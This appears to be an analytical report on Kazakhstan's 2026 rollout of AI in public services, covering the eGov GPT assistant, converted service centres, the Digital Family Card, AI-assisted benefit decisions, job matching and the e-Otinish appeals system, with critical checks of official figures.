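Madiyev gave this sentence as an example on 11 August, according to Тастанова's *Незримый ассистент* (2026), an article in the newspaper Vremya. He said eGov GPT would identify the service, prepare the application and see the matter through to a result. The table adds the steps in between and shows which steps officials have described and which are inferred.

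| Step | What happens | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | The parent types or says the sentence in Kazakh or Russian | Documented |
| Choosing the service | The assistant settles on first-grade enrolment | Documented, but the method is inferred |
| Fetching data | State databases supply the family's details | Documented for eGov Mobile, inferred for eGov GPT |
| Preparing the form | The assistant completes the application | Documented |
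| Confirmation | The parent checks the form and signs it | Announced for AlemGPT, inferred for eGov GPT |
| Sending | The application goes to the body that decides | Inferred |
| Result | The parent learns the outcome | Documented in general terms only |

The parent hasn't said whether she wants to enrol the child or get help with the cost of a uniform. If she means enrolment, she also hasn't named the school or the language of instruction. The assistant probably chooses from a fixed list of services, which would stop it from inventing one, and then asks for whatever is missing.

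eGov GPT should not have to ask users for much information. The profile in the eGov Mobile app already shows data on the user's family, health and employment from various state databases, according to eGov.kz's *The eGov Mobile application*. According to its App Store description, the app also takes users' details from their eGov account so they don't have to enter them. If eGov GPT uses the same data, it will fill in the child's name and home address for the parent. If she has twins, it will also have to recognize that she needs two applications.

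Confirmation may involve a biometric check, as in Mun's school-transfer example for AlemGPT. eGov Mobile users can already link their digital signature to a four-digit PIN or the phone's face or fingerprint recognition, so signing takes a second or two.

Sending the form is the least clear step in this example. eGov.kz's *Portal's news* (2026) announced on 26 May that applications for first grade would move in 2026 to OQU, a separate education platform, so eGov itself no longer took these applications by the time Madiyev used the example. eGov GPT may pass the completed form to OQU, or it may just send the parent there, which would be little more than the older assistant, eGov AI, did when it directed users to the right section. None of the official accounts lists the 50 services, so it is uncertain whether school enrolment is one of them.

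The assistant also has no control over how long a decision takes. At the same August meeting, Madiyev complained that about 3,000 applications for utility connections had been stuck with monopoly suppliers for more than three months, the Prime Minister's office reported. The limit is five working days. Preparing such an application in two minutes instead of twenty would make little difference to an applicant who then waits months for a decision.

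### Why acting is harder than answering

eGov GPT has to choose the service, fetch the right records and complete the form. If, hypothetically, it got each step right 95% of the time and mistakes were independent, it would get all three right in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). About 143 out of 1,000 requests would go wrong, compared with 50 for an assistant that only named the service.

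Mistakes at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because one vague message can cause trouble at every step for the same person. If each of three steps is right 95% of the time, the overall success rate is between 85% and 95%, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. If mistakes were independent, the developers would have to get each step right about 98.3% of the time to reach 95% overall.

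The parent's confirmation is supposed to catch the remaining mistakes, and it should work well for facts she knows. She will notice a misspelled name, an old address or a school on the other side of town, as long as the screen shows them.

She is much less likely to notice that the form is for the wrong service, since someone who knew the state's list of services would hardly need the assistant. The limited coverage makes this mistake more likely, because someone whose problem falls outside the 50 services may get a form for the closest one, and every field on it could be correct. Omissions, such as a missing application for the second twin, are also hard to spot.

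If users caught two-thirds of the 143 mistakes, about 48 wrong applications per 1,000 would still be submitted. A better confirmation screen could reduce this number. Besides showing the completed fields, it could state in one plain sentence what the application asks for and who will decide, and offer two or three other requests the user might have meant.

### QazTech and eGov 3.0

eGov GPT depends on the agencies' own systems, which they used to build separately. On QazTech, these systems have shared security rules and round-the-clock monitoring. By presidential decree, agencies may no longer create information systems outside the platform. This moratorium has applied since the beginning of 2026, according to The Astana Times' *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push* (2026). QazTech itself began operating on 1 April, so some new projects may have had to wait three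 months.

The Prime Minister's office says that new services now launch in weeks or months instead of several years. It partly credits "vibe-coding", in which a developer describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. This suits a simple application form, but code that can change a property register needs careful, time-consuming review whether a person or a model wrote it.

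The plan for moving existing systems runs for two years. In August Madiyev said that 39 systems were due to move in 2026 and that work on 36 of them was nearly complete. Ten systems were fully running on QazTech, and agencies were moving or building another 25 outside the plan. On 6 October he said that the year's plan was 92% complete, according to Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026). Since 36 is 92% of 39, this may be the August figure again, with "nearly complete" now counted as complete. Citizens may be able to use considerably fewer than 36 systems on the new platform.

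Madiyev also said that failures had practically stopped once systems moved to QazTech. His example was first-grade enrolment, which the ministry rebuilt on the platform with the education ministry and the telecommunications company Kazakhtelecom. By August the service was in its second month without a failure and had processed more than 365,000 applications.

This is a fairly demanding test because so many parents apply within a few weeks. But it covers only one service in one season, and Madiyev did not say how many failures there were the year before. "Failure" presumably means an outage, so it would not include an application that the system accepted but sent to the wrong school.

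Some support comes from outside the government. Аскаров reports that Lozovaya, the bank manager who described how slow databases drive customers away, said in September that infrastructure used to cause a large share of failures but that the type of problem had changed.

The e-Government Gateway carried more than 19 billion transactions in the past year, or about 600 a second, and its load grows by 25% a year. The new gateway has 2.5 times the capacity of the old one. If the old one was full, the new one would fill up in about four years at that growth rate. Assistants could fill it sooner, because an assistant may query several registers to answer one message.

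In August the ministry also launched eGov 3.0, a new version of the portal built on QazTech. Madiyev said it removes unnecessary requirements and steps. At launch, only some of the popular services were available in the new form, and he told central agencies to speed up rebuilding the rest. Rebuilding services may help people more than the assistant does. If a service no longer requires a certificate, neither the applicant nor the software has to find the right one.

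### From 50 services to 150

eGov GPT's coverage has barely grown since the summer. It had 50 services on 11 August and 51 on 6 October, and Ahn still put the number at about 50 on 30 November. Bektenov's target is 150 by the end of 2026. To meet it, the ministry would have to add about 100 services in December, after adding one in eight weeks between August and October. It could release a large batch at once, since services built on one platform probably share many parts, but it will more likely miss the deadline.

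Even 150 services would be less than 12% of the total, but they could cover a much larger share of requests, because people use a few services far more than the rest. Official figures conflict on the size of that share and on several other points.

| Subject | Figure | Figure that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Use, April to August | More than 150,000 uses | More than 150,000 citizens |
| Coverage in August | 50 services make up about 30% of requests | Ten services make up 79–80% of traffic |
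| Services by the end of 2026 | 150 in total | At least another 150 |
| Coverage by the end of 2026 | 70% of requests | 80% of traffic |

In two accounts of the same meeting, the Prime Minister's office gave 150,000 both as the number of times citizens had used the assistant and as the number of citizens who had used it. The first is more likely, since Pokidaev and The Astana Times also give the figure as uses. If each person used it twice on average, the number of people would be 75,000.

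The coverage figures are harder to explain. Madiyev described the 50 services as the most requested, so they must include the top ten. Two weeks later, according to The Astana Times, Konyashkin said those ten alone covered 79–80%. The 50 should cover at least that much. The two men may have been counting different things. Konyashkin's share closely matches an older figure for requests at Public Service Centers, while Madiyev may have included online requests.

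Another possibility is that eGov GPT lacks some of the most requested services. In the Kostanay region, people most often come to the centers to register property and vehicles and to get passports and identity cards, according to Vremya's *Госуслуги - без проблем* (2026). Some of these services are difficult to complete in a chat, and a list without them could easily cover only 30% of requests.

In October, Madiyev said that the 150 most requested services would make up 80% of all traffic. If the top ten already make up that much, the other 140 add almost nothing.

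Konyashkin spoke of adding at least 150 more services, which would bring the total to 200. But the target in both Bektenov's instruction and Madiyev's October speech is 150 in total, so that is the fairer figure to judge the ministry by.

By late August, people had obtained more than 20,000 services through eGov GPT, The Astana Times reports, or about one for every seven or eight of the assistant's 150,000 uses. Some of the other users only had a question or wanted to see what the assistant could do, and some applications were still waiting for a decision, so the remaining uses were not all failures. The 20,000 may also be an older count than the 150,000. The ministry could clarify this by publishing how many applications users started, sent and had approved.

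eGov GPT still handles a very small share of eGov services. By the official count for 2026, eGov delivers about 5 million services a month, so the assistant's 20,000 over four months would be roughly one in a thousand. The assistant can also account for only a small part of the smooth school enrolment, because even if all 20,000 services had been first-grade applications, they would make up only about 5% of the 365,000.

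### The converted Public Service Centers

Bektenov also set a deadline of the end of 2026 for regional governors and the state corporation that runs the Public Service Centers to convert centers in every region into what officials call "AI offices". In January, when the plan still involved AlemGPT, officials compared the future centers to Apple Stores, where staff help people with digital tasks instead of paperwork.

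The design gives 70% of the floor to an express zone, where visitors serve themselves at terminals with eGov GPT. Consultants work in an expert zone that takes up 20%, and the remaining 10% is for teaching people to use digital services. There is no general queue.

When the Shymkent office opened in September, Vremya reported that visitors sit in front of large screens and that the office has fast scanners and a terminal where people can apply for an identity card or passport in a few minutes. Pokidaev writes that the plan is to let people collect the finished document from a parcel locker, even at weekends. The locker, which needs no AI, may be the best part of the design for someone who works from Monday to Friday.

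The first office opened on 4 June in Zhezkazgan, a mining city in central Kazakhstan. Turkestan, Astana and Satpayev followed, and by 11 August the four had served more than 4,000 people, or about 60 a day in total, counting from 4 June. The fifth opened in Shymkent. On 17 November the ministry counted nine, the latest in Taraz, according to Ahn. On 7 December, as an office opened in Kostanay, Vremya reported that similar ones were operating in 12 regions.

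The pace has picked up, but the year-end target is still in doubt. In early October, four regions had an office and ten more were due to have premises ready by the end of the year. The other six still had to find the money and set a date, Vremya reported. These 20 cover all of the country's regions and its three largest cities. Reaching twelve regions by early December is good progress towards 14, but reaching 20 depends on the six that were furthest behind.

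One office in a region also does little for most of the people who live there, such as a villager three hours from the new office in Kostanay. Arman Kenzhegaliyev, the head of the state corporation, said the corporation would cover the regional capitals and large cities first and then consider the district centers.

### Why visits fell by 30%

Officials regularly cite a 30% fall at the centers, but they don't agree on what fell or since when. The Prime Minister's office has described it both as a fall in visits and as a fall in applications to the centers' operators. The two differ because someone who comes in and uses a terminal makes a visit without applying to an operator. Konyashkin compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, while Madiyev, in Tastanova's account, spoke of "recent years".

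eGov GPT can't have caused much of the fall. By the end of June it had been running for less than three months, and the first converted office for less than four weeks. The Kostanay region alone took about 176,000 applications at its counters in the first half of 2026. If the 30% fall applied there too, this was about 75,000 fewer than a year earlier. That is nearly four times the number of services eGov GPT had delivered in the whole country by late August.

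A better explanation is that popular services moved online. The Prime Minister's office names first-time vehicle registration, cadastral passports (technical documents for a property), residence registration and digital signatures. Banking apps, such as the one from Lozovaya's bank, also take some of the requests.

Some visits ended because the state no longer offers the service in person. Since 13 April 2026, labour migrants have been able to obtain and extend work permits only online, according to eGov.kz. A rule like this reduces visits even if every applicant finds the website harder to use than applying in person.

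Self-service has grown much faster than visits have fallen. People in the Kostanay region obtained more than 441,000 services by themselves in the first half of 2026, 259,000 more than a year earlier. Assuming the same 30% fall, at most 75,000 of the extra services replaced an application at a counter. The rest may be services that people would not have travelled for, such as a certificate they wanted just in case.

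### People who cannot or will not use a terminal

A visitor who can't use a terminal can go to a consultant or learn how in the training zone. Training makes sense for someone who will need several services a year, but the office should let an 80-year-old man who has come for one certificate get it without a lesson.

eGov GPT accepts speech as well as text, which helps people who see poorly or type slowly. Konyashkin has said that it also understands the mixture of Kazakh and Russian that many people speak. But the terminals are in an open hall, where a visitor who asks about a disability benefit or a debt may have to do so within earshot of strangers. Some people will prefer to type for this reason, and those who can't type will need a private place to talk.

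Other visitors could use a terminal but don't want to, because they distrust facial recognition or want a person to be responsible for the paperwork. Konyashkin answers that people also doubted digital documents at first and later got used to them. He is probably right about most people, but those who don't get used to the terminals will still need identity cards.

How well the offices serve these visitors will depend mainly on the number of consultants, and the government has not said what the change means for staffing, Pokidaev notes. Suppose an office has 300 visitors a day and one in four needs a consultant for 15 minutes, which adds up to almost 19 hours of work. Three consultants could do it in a little over six hours each, but two would need more than nine hours each and would have to turn people away at closing time. The express zone could still be half empty. The corporation should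 publish the wait for a consultant separately, because the overall average would look good even then, since most visitors never wait.

Consultants also need a clear rule about confirming applications. When a visitor is struggling at a terminal, pressing "confirm" is quicker for the consultant than explaining the form. If the consultant does this, the visitor signs an application they have never read, and nobody who knows the facts of their case has checked it.

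## AI in decisions on benefits, jobs and citizens' appeals

When eGov GPT picks the wrong form, the applicant loses some time. Other systems help officials decide whether a family gets money or whether a person counts as disabled, and a mistake there can cost a household part of its income for months.

### The Digital Family Card

The state's main tool for finding families in need is the Digital Family Card, a profile of each household compiled from government databases. Pokidaev dates it to 2022, but the labour ministry's text, published in Nomad's *Как цифровая карта семьи определяет уровень благополучия* (2026), gives 1 January 2023. The card covers 20.6 million people in 6.2 million families, nearly the whole population.

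Software gives each family points in eight areas, including income, housing, health and farming. The points place the family in one of five categories, from A (high well-being) to E (economically and socially vulnerable), and the system recalculates the result every month. The ministry approved the method in 2023 and changed some criteria in June 2026, according to Nasha Gazeta's *Как в Казахстане будут определять, что семье не нужны пособия?* (2026). The ministry says the card has 59 indicators, while Mun said 100 in his August speech, perhaps because he included data that don't affect the score.

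This is a points system with written rules, and it doesn't need a language model. Families benefit because they can look up their status on eGov and compare it with the rules.

The card began as a way to find people who qualify for help. *Некоторые пособия станут недоступными для обеспеченных казахстанцев* (Radio Azattyq, 2026) reports a resolution under which the government will also use it to refuse some payments to families in categories A and B from 1 January 2027. The change affects 14 kinds of payment out of a total of 36 or 39 (official accounts differ). Azattyq reported a week later that more than half a million people are in the two categories, or about 2.4% of everyone on the card.

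### What AI has done so far

In August 2026 the Prime Minister's office reported three uses of AI in social protection. AI had helped assess living conditions in 99,000 cases of targeted social assistance, which is aid for poor households. It had also been used in 151,000 disability cases and in 12,000 cases where the state provided a service automatically.

Only the first use, assessing housing, comes with any explanation. It appears to rely on computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. The software presumably assesses a home's condition from photographs, which would spare an official some of the inspection work. By mid-October it had processed more than 183,000 applications with an accuracy above 89%, according to Ak Zhaiyk's *Казахстан сохранит полный объем госпомощи для нуждающихся* (2026). The government stressed that the result is only a recommendation.

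At 89% accuracy, about 20,000 of the 183,000 recommendations would have been wrong. But accuracy alone is not enough to judge a system like this. If 85% of applicants live in poor housing, a program that answers "poor housing" every time, without looking at any photographs, is 85% accurate. Calling a decent flat poor costs the state some money, whereas calling a damp, overcrowded house decent may deprive a family of assistance, so the ministry should publish the two error rates separately.

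The official account doesn't make clear whether the AI summarised medical records in the disability cases or proposed decisions. A bad summary does little harm if the doctor reads the full file anyway, but a wrong proposal to refuse disability status is much more serious because the person could lose a pension.

AI's role in the 12,000 automatic services is just as unclear. Prime Minister Bektenov cited the benefit for mothers of large families as a model for instant services. Ordinary software can check that entitlement by counting children in the birth records, so it is hard to see what AI would add.

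### The plan for October

The government also planned to give AI a larger role from October. According to Pokidaev, AI would search government databases for people likely to qualify for payments. A citizen would submit one application, the system would collect the information and draft a decision, and the local authority would make the final decision.

It is unclear whether this has started. Ak Zhaiyk's account of a government meeting that month covers computer vision and the Family Card but not draft decisions. In November Bektenov told a member of parliament that the card "can be used" to identify people who may need support, according to 365info.kz's *Цифровую карту семьи дополнят новой функцией* (2026). He said the next stage would be assessing how much daily help older people need. He seems to be describing a plan rather than a running service.

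The best argument for the plan is that many people who qualify for help never apply. A grandmother raising two children in a village may not know that a payment exists, or may be ashamed to ask for it. If the state already holds the records that prove she is entitled to it, it makes little sense to wait for her to apply. Bektenov also wants to curb fraud. Kazpravda.kz reported that he told ministers in August that social payment fraud had led to many criminal cases.

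Mun said about 8.7 million services had been provided proactively. It would be more useful to know how many went to people who would otherwise have missed out, because a parent who would have applied the next morning anyway saves only a little effort, while the grandmother gains a monthly income.

Mistakes in the search for recipients are also easy to miss. An official can reject the draft if the AI wrongly lists a well-off family, but if it overlooks the grandmother, there is no draft to check, and she won't complain about a payment she has never heard of. The ministry could find such cases by having social workers visit a random sample of families the AI did not select.

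### Wrong categories and old data

The new rules have already caused disputes. In October a mother of several children in Turkestan said two visitors had told her that her family was in category A. They pointed to her house and car and asked her to give up her benefits voluntarily by January, Ak Zhaiyk reported. She replied that she had bought the car on credit, was on maternity leave and paid for a child's special classes herself.

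The regional social protection department confirmed that its staff were visiting families in categories A and B, but blamed the conflict on a misunderstanding. The labour ministry has said that owning a house or car is not in itself a reason to refuse help. In the ministry's example, a category A family has an income of more than 350,000 tenge per person. The article doesn't give the woman's income, so her category may have been correct. But if staff cited only the house and car, they explained the system badly.

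Loans are a weak point because a family's debts may be harder for the state to see than its property. Labour Minister Askarbek Yertayev has said the revised method will count household expenses and loans, including mortgages, according to Вечерний Бишкек's *В Казахстане обновят правила работы цифровой карты семьи с 2027 года* (2026). Jas Alash reported that work to connect the card to commercial banks was due to begin only in December, weeks before the new rules take effect. The government plans to introduce the rules in two pilot stages between January and April 2027, which leaves some time to find mistakes.

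Monthly recalculation helps, but a family's category can still be out of date. If a father loses his job on 5 February, just after the system has calculated the family's category, the card will count his wages until March, or until April if his employer reports the dismissal late. A family that notices a mistake can ask the labour ministry's local department or the local authority to check it. Officials trace the error to its source, and under the new rules the agency that supplied the wrong data must correct it. The category then changes at the next assessment without a new application. The ministry's explanation doesn't cover payments the family missed in the meantime.

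Final approval by an official is meant to catch errors caused by faulty data. But if an official receives 40 drafts a day and 89% are right, four or five will be wrong and will look just like the others. After a few weeks of mostly correct drafts, anyone would be tempted to approve them unread. The family may also lose the rights that come with a fully automated decision, because the official's approval may mean the decision no longer counts as one. Managers could test whether officials are checking the drafts by adding a few with known errors and counting how many they catch.

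An incident in Pavlodar shows how payment errors affect people, although nobody has linked it to AI. Families of disabled children received messages asking them to return benefits that the city had paid twice, according to a November report in Vremya. The local administration called the messages fake and promised that nobody would have to repay anything, but it admitted making the double payments and blamed a technical fault. It disciplined the employee who had supplied the details for returning the money, but did not say who would be held responsible for the fault.

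Officials have published no error rates for these systems apart from the 89% accuracy figure. There are no figures for how often officials reject the AI's recommendation, how many families have had their category corrected or how many have won an appeal. The government does report that 480,355 needy families moved to a higher category in 2025, and another 464,158 in 2026 by mid-October. Some surely became better off, but others may have moved because the ministry changed the criteria in June or because a database was updated. The figures are also hard to interpret without the number of families who moved down.

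### Matching people with jobs

The labour ministry tested its Digital Employment Service in the Pavlodar region in July 2026. The system compares state data on an unemployed person's occupation, qualifications and skills with employers' requirements. When it finds a match, it sends an offer through eGov, the state job site Enbek.kz or a text message. It can also suggest training, or a move to another region with a suitable vacancy.

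The ministry sent 39,000 messages, and 962 recipients later found work, or about 2.5% if each person received one message. Pokidaev points out that these figures don't show how many people got a job because of the service. The 962 would include anyone who ignored the message and found work another way, such as through relatives, advertisements or a former employer.

To measure the effect, the ministry needs to know how many similar people would have found work without a message.

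| Similar people who find work without a message | Expected among 39,000 | Jobs due to the service |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 390 | 572 |
| 2% | 780 | 182 |
| 2.5% | 975 | None |

The best comparison group would come from the same list of jobseekers. The ministry could choose half of them at random, send offers only to that half and count how many in each half had a job three months later. Random selection would make the two halves similar in age, skills and motivation. With 19,500 people in each, a difference of about 0.3 percentage points, or 60 jobs, would be enough to distinguish from chance. The other half could receive their offers after the test.

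Comparing Pavlodar with another region would be less reliable, because a factory opening or a harvest could change employment in only one of them. Comparing people who opened the message with those who ignored it would be even less reliable, because people who read job offers are probably looking harder for work.

The service was due to start in Mangystau, an oil region in the west, in September and to reach every region by the end of the year. The ministry couldn't contact everyone at once, so the expansion was a good opportunity for a randomized test. Even without proof that it works, the service may be worth having, because text messages are cheap and an unsuitable offer does little harm as long as people can ignore it without losing benefits.

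### How AI handles citizens' appeals

Citizens can complain about a decision or ask an agency a question through e-Otinish, the national appeals system. NITEC has added an AI assistant for the officials who reply. According to eGov.kz, a language model first summarises the letter. Another model sorts it by topic and labels its tone as negative, neutral or positive, so that urgent cases stand out. The assistant then drafts a reply, which officials can rate. The assistant also combines many appeals into reports on common problems, such as a sudden rise in complaints about one service.

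A few ministries and other bodies began a pilot on 19 May 2025, and eGov.kz later reported more than 65,000 processed appeals. In July 2026 Madiyev put the total at more than 2 million, according to the Prime Minister's office. A month later Mun gave a lower figure, more than 1.2 million across 16 state bodies.

Mun may have used an older figure, or the two may have counted different things, such as all appeals the AI had summarised versus only those for which it had drafted a reply. Either total is possible, since e-Otinish receives over 600,000 appeals a month and an assistant that summarised them all would pass 2 million in a little over three months.

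The figures that show what the AI has to handle across the whole system come from *"Сырғытпа жауаптар" цифрлық жүйені қайда апара жатыр?* (2026), a critical Jas Alash article whose title refers to evasive replies.

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 5,882,116 | 5,692,828 |
| Forwarded to another body | 1,726,625 (29.4%) | 1,793,007 (31.5%) |
| Not considered | Not given | 418,919 (7.4%) |
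| Complaints | 369,555 (6.3%) | 425,601 (7.5%) |
| Missed deadlines | 4,489 (0.08%) | 3,847 (0.07%) |

Officials miss the reply deadline in fewer than one case in a thousand, but people complain that agencies pass their letters around or send formal answers that solve nothing. Zhanar Kazybaeva, who lives in Astana, asked for a meeting with the health minister about her mother's case. The ministry forwarded her request to a city health department, and it ended up at her mother's clinic in Almaty. She explained several times that she wanted a meeting, but each time the request went back down the same chain.

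### Spam filters and draft replies

In August Alibek Sailanbaev, NITEC's managing director for AI, described plans to give the assistant more of this work. It would help register appeals, find the relevant law and choose the agency and official to handle each one. It would also mark spam and draft replies for officials to check, Ak Zhaiyk reported. Sailanbaev said preparing an answer would take minutes instead of hours.

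Better routing could help a lot, since almost a third of appeals go to another body. It would not necessarily have helped Kazybaeva, because software that sorts by topic might well send a letter about a patient in Almaty to the clinic too.

The filter is riskier. Sailanbaev said the AI could mark an appeal as spam "or unfounded". Software can recognise an advertisement from its text, but an official has to look into a complaint to tell whether it is unfounded. A pensioner who writes for the fifth time because nobody has repaired a leaking roof may look like a spammer. An official who sees the label "unfounded" before reading the letter is likely to look for reasons to agree with it.

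Draft replies could also make the evasive answers more common if agencies train the model on polite, empty replies from the past. The political scientist Aibek Kumysbekov told Jas Alash that the state should judge officials by how many problems they solve as well as by how quickly they answer. Both measures would also be a good test of the assistant.

The part of the system that citizens use has since changed. Ak Zhaiyk reported that by 3 December NITEC had launched eOtinish 2.0, which uses AI to help people write an appeal and suggest which agency should receive it. Users check the text and can change the recipient. A "smart assistant" answers common questions from information that state bodies have checked, so some people won't need to send an appeal. The presidential administration says that about 80% of appeals are information requests, applications and other everyday matters, so the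 assistant could make many appeals unnecessary. Official appeals still generally take up to 15 working days.

Making appeals easier to write may also increase their number. The researcher Chris Schmitz has collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where AI may be increasing the number of applications and complaints, according to InternetUA's *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (2026). For example, complaints to the housing ombudsman in the United Kingdom rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Schmitz doesn't claim to have proved that AI caused the increases. In Kazakhstan, appeals were on course to grow by 29% in 2026 before eOtinish 2.0 appeared, so the new version can't have caused that rise, though it could contribute to later ones.

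### What officials expect for their own jobs

On 6 October journalists asked Bakhtiyar Mukhametkaliev, a vice-minister for AI, whether officials feared losing their jobs. According to Vremya, he said the aim was to make staff more effective and there was no fear of AI replacing people. He acknowledged that AI would affect some professions, as the steam engine had.

According to Mukhametkaliev, officials spend much of their time answering instructions, checking information and getting other departments to agree to documents. AI would find the information, summarise it and draft the answers. The government aims to raise efficiency by up to 30%, though he didn't explain how it would measure this.

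For staff who answer appeals, a 30% gain would roughly offset one year's growth in appeals at the 2026 rate, so they would be about as busy as before. This supports his view that jobs are safe for now. But staff would spend more of the day checking the software's drafts and less writing replies themselves. If managers count only replies, an official who spends an hour finding out why the pensioner's roof still leaks will look less efficient than a colleague who approves 20 drafts in that time.

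## One assistant for all agencies, and how to test it

In the second half of 2026 the government began to make eGov GPT the single point of access to its AI agents. On 11 August Madiyev said eGov GPT should become "a universal AI assistant" for all dealings between citizens and the state, The Astana Times reported. By the end of November, according to Ahn, central government bodies had orders to stop building AI agents for citizens unless those agents connect to eGov GPT.

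Ahn mentions the order in an opinion article but doesn't quote it or say who issued it or when, so its exact wording is uncertain. It probably didn't come from the government meeting of 11 August, because the Prime Minister's office listed five groups of instructions from that meeting and none of them concerns agencies' own agents.

The government had already done something similar with mobile apps. *Kazakhstan to Merge All Government Mobile Services into eGov and Aitu* (kt.kz, 20 October 2025) reported decisions by the Digital Headquarters, which Bektenov chairs. One of them, published on primeminister.kz, bans state bodies and their subordinate organisations from developing separate apps. They have to put their services on eGov or on Aitu, a domestic digital platform. The moratorium on new systems outside QazTech followed in 2026.

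The idea of a single entry point for the agents predates the order. In January, according to Tengrinews, Madiyev promised that AlemGPT users would not have to switch between services. In April, El.kz described the 50 agents as an ecosystem led by AlemGPT. If Ahn's account is right, the main change since then is that agencies no longer have a choice.

### What happens to the 50 agents

Under the 2025 plan, the ministry would develop the agents together with all government agencies, Astana Hub reported. Citizens might have used a tax adviser, a consular adviser and a consumer-rights helper as separate products. Under the new order, these become parts of one assistant with a single chat window, and citizens may never see their names.

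Many of the agents would stay outside the single assistant because the order, as Ahn reports it, covers only agents for citizens. Of the 15 or so agents whose main users are reasonably clear, seven serve citizens or both citizens and firms. Doctors, police operators and budget officials can keep their own tools. The order also covers only central bodies, so a city administration could presumably still build an assistant for its residents.

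It is unclear what "connect" means. If someone asks about VAT, eGov GPT might just give them a link to the tax adviser. It might instead pass the whole conversation to the adviser, which would reply directly. Or it might send the adviser a question and use the reply to write its own answer. The last option would feel smoothest to the user, but eGov GPT could introduce mistakes when it rewrites the reply. If it shortens "you must register if your turnover exceeds the threshold" to "you must register", a small shop below the threshold gets bad advice even though the adviser's reply was correct.

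The number of agents is an even less useful measure once they are parts of one system, because developers can divide the same software into five agents or fifteen. El.kz's April report describes a better measure, the number of actions saved. For example, if a parent used to fill in twelve fields and now checks two, the assistant saves ten actions. To use this measure, the ministry would have to record how many actions each service took before introducing the assistant, and count any time users spend correcting it.

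There will also be more than one entry point to government services for some time. Firms have eGov Business, with about 35,000 users a month, and in August Bektenov told the economy ministry to move business support measures there. The government is also expanding public services on Aitu, which has 6.8 million users, more than a million of them active each month. A self-employed tutor with children may still have to work out where to ask.

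### One assistant compared with many

A single assistant saves a lot of repeated work. If 20 agencies build their own, each needs speech recognition for Kazakh and Russian, a secure sign-in and a way to handle messages that mix the two languages. With a shared assistant, one team can build all of this once. But each agency still has to keep its own answers current. Someone at the tax authority has to update the tax answers when a rate changes, and those answers will go out of date if the authority assumes the eGov GPT team is doing it.

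A shared assistant makes quality control easier because the ministry can set one standard and publish results for every service in the same form. It also makes quality control harder, because a change to a shared part affects every agency at once. For example, a new language model might answer housing questions better but tax questions worse. If engineers switched to it a week before a filing deadline, the tax authority would have no version of its own to fall back on. According to Ahn, eGov GPT can use several language models, including AlemLLM, so a good test result with one doesn't guarantee good results with the others.

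One assistant could help people most with routing, which means sending a request to the right service. With separate agents, people have to find the right one themselves. Suppose they do so 80% of the time, the shared assistant does so 95% of the time, and the right agent answers correctly 90% of the time. People would then get correct answers 72% of the time with separate agents and 85.5% with the shared assistant. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the shared assistant has to choose the right agent more often than people do.

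This gets harder as the assistant covers more services. With 50 services there are 1,225 pairs it could confuse, and with 150 there are 11,175. Most of these pairs have nothing in common, such as gas connections and passports, but permanent and temporary address registration are much easier to mix up. In October Madiyev said that 40% of services should be based on AI by 2028, Astana TV reported. If all of these went through eGov GPT, it would have to choose among about 520. The ministry should retest the old services whenever it adds new ones, because a request that used to reach the right form may now go to a new service with a similar name.

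An outage is also worse with one assistant. With separate assistants, people could still use the consular one if the tax adviser stopped working. If eGov GPT stops working, every visitor at a terminal in the new service offices will turn to the consultants, who have a fifth of the floor. Switching language models helps if a model has failed, but not if the fault is in the sign-in system or the gateway. The best protection is to keep the ordinary eGov menu working and let the terminals open it without the assistant.

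A single assistant makes it harder for citizens to tell who is responsible for a wrong answer. Suppose a woman asks how long she has to return a faulty phone and gets the wrong number of days. With a separate consumer-rights agent, she would see which agency runs it and could complain there. With eGov GPT, the assistant may have consulted the wrong agent, the right agent may have used an old text, or the assistant may have garbled a correct reply. The AI law puts most duties on a system's owner, and the assistant and the agents may have different owners. She can't be expected to find out which part failed. The ministry should accept complaints about anything eGov GPT tells people, and use its logs to settle responsibility with the agencies afterwards.

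A single entry point is probably better for citizens overall, because the agents were supposed to help people who don't know which service to ask for. But it removes the natural limit on how many people one bad component can mislead.

Russia is moving in the same direction with Gosuslugi, its public services portal. Deputy minister Sergei Tsvetkov named three goals for 2026, according to Российская газета's *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты* (2026): provide the 50 most popular services through dialogue, teach the portal's assistant, Robot Max, more than 500 new topics, and put a Robot Max widget on 1,200 websites of federal and regional bodies. His minister, Maksut Shadaev, said on 27 November that Gosuslugi could become a universal national agent because the state already knows a lot about the portal's users, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев допустил преобразование «Госуслуг»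 в национального ИИ-агента* (2026).

Kazakhstan could sensibly copy the widget, because someone who starts on the wrong agency's website would still find the same assistant there. But Tsvetkov's goals, like most of the Kazakh ones, count services, topics and websites, so an assistant could meet all three and still give wrong answers.

### Exporting eGov, and perhaps eGov GPT

Since December 2023, Kazakhstan has signed agreements to transfer eGov modules to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo, Ahn writes. The modules include Smart Bridge, which connects information systems, and Smart Data Ukimet, which analyses government data. KazAID, the country's development aid agency, covers the transfers with grants, so the recipients don't pay for the modules. In September the ITU added specifications based on Smart Data Ukimet to its global repository.

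eGov GPT is not among these modules. Ahn suggests that it could be the next candidate, and other people have shown interest in Kazakhstan's AI services more generally. Ahn cites Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice president responsible for digital technology and AI, who said in June that the country had a good chance of exporting them. At a forum in Astana in October, the head of Georgia's Digital Governance Agency, Sandro Tsirekidze, said that Georgia wanted to study Kazakhstan's approach in detail and consider using it, according to Astana TV's *AI & Digital Bridge 2026* (2026). This was a friendly remark by a guest on a panel about eGov 3.0, so it is weak evidence that Georgia will adopt anything.

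An assistant is harder to export than an analytics system, which can draw charts from Togo's data much as it does from Kazakhstan's. eGov GPT uses Kazakhstan's forms, legal texts and state registers, so another country would have to replace most of what makes the assistant useful and would also need a model that works in its own languages. AlemLLM's good scores in Kazakh would be of little use in Togo, where the official language is French, or in Sierra Leone, where many people speak Krio.

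Running costs are another obstacle. The recipient of a free assistant still has to pay for computing, which is expensive for a model as large as AlemLLM. Kazakhstan could offer to run the assistant in Astana, but then another country's citizens would send their questions abroad. Kazakhstan doesn't let its own officials use AI models on foreign servers, and other governments may also object to relying on them.

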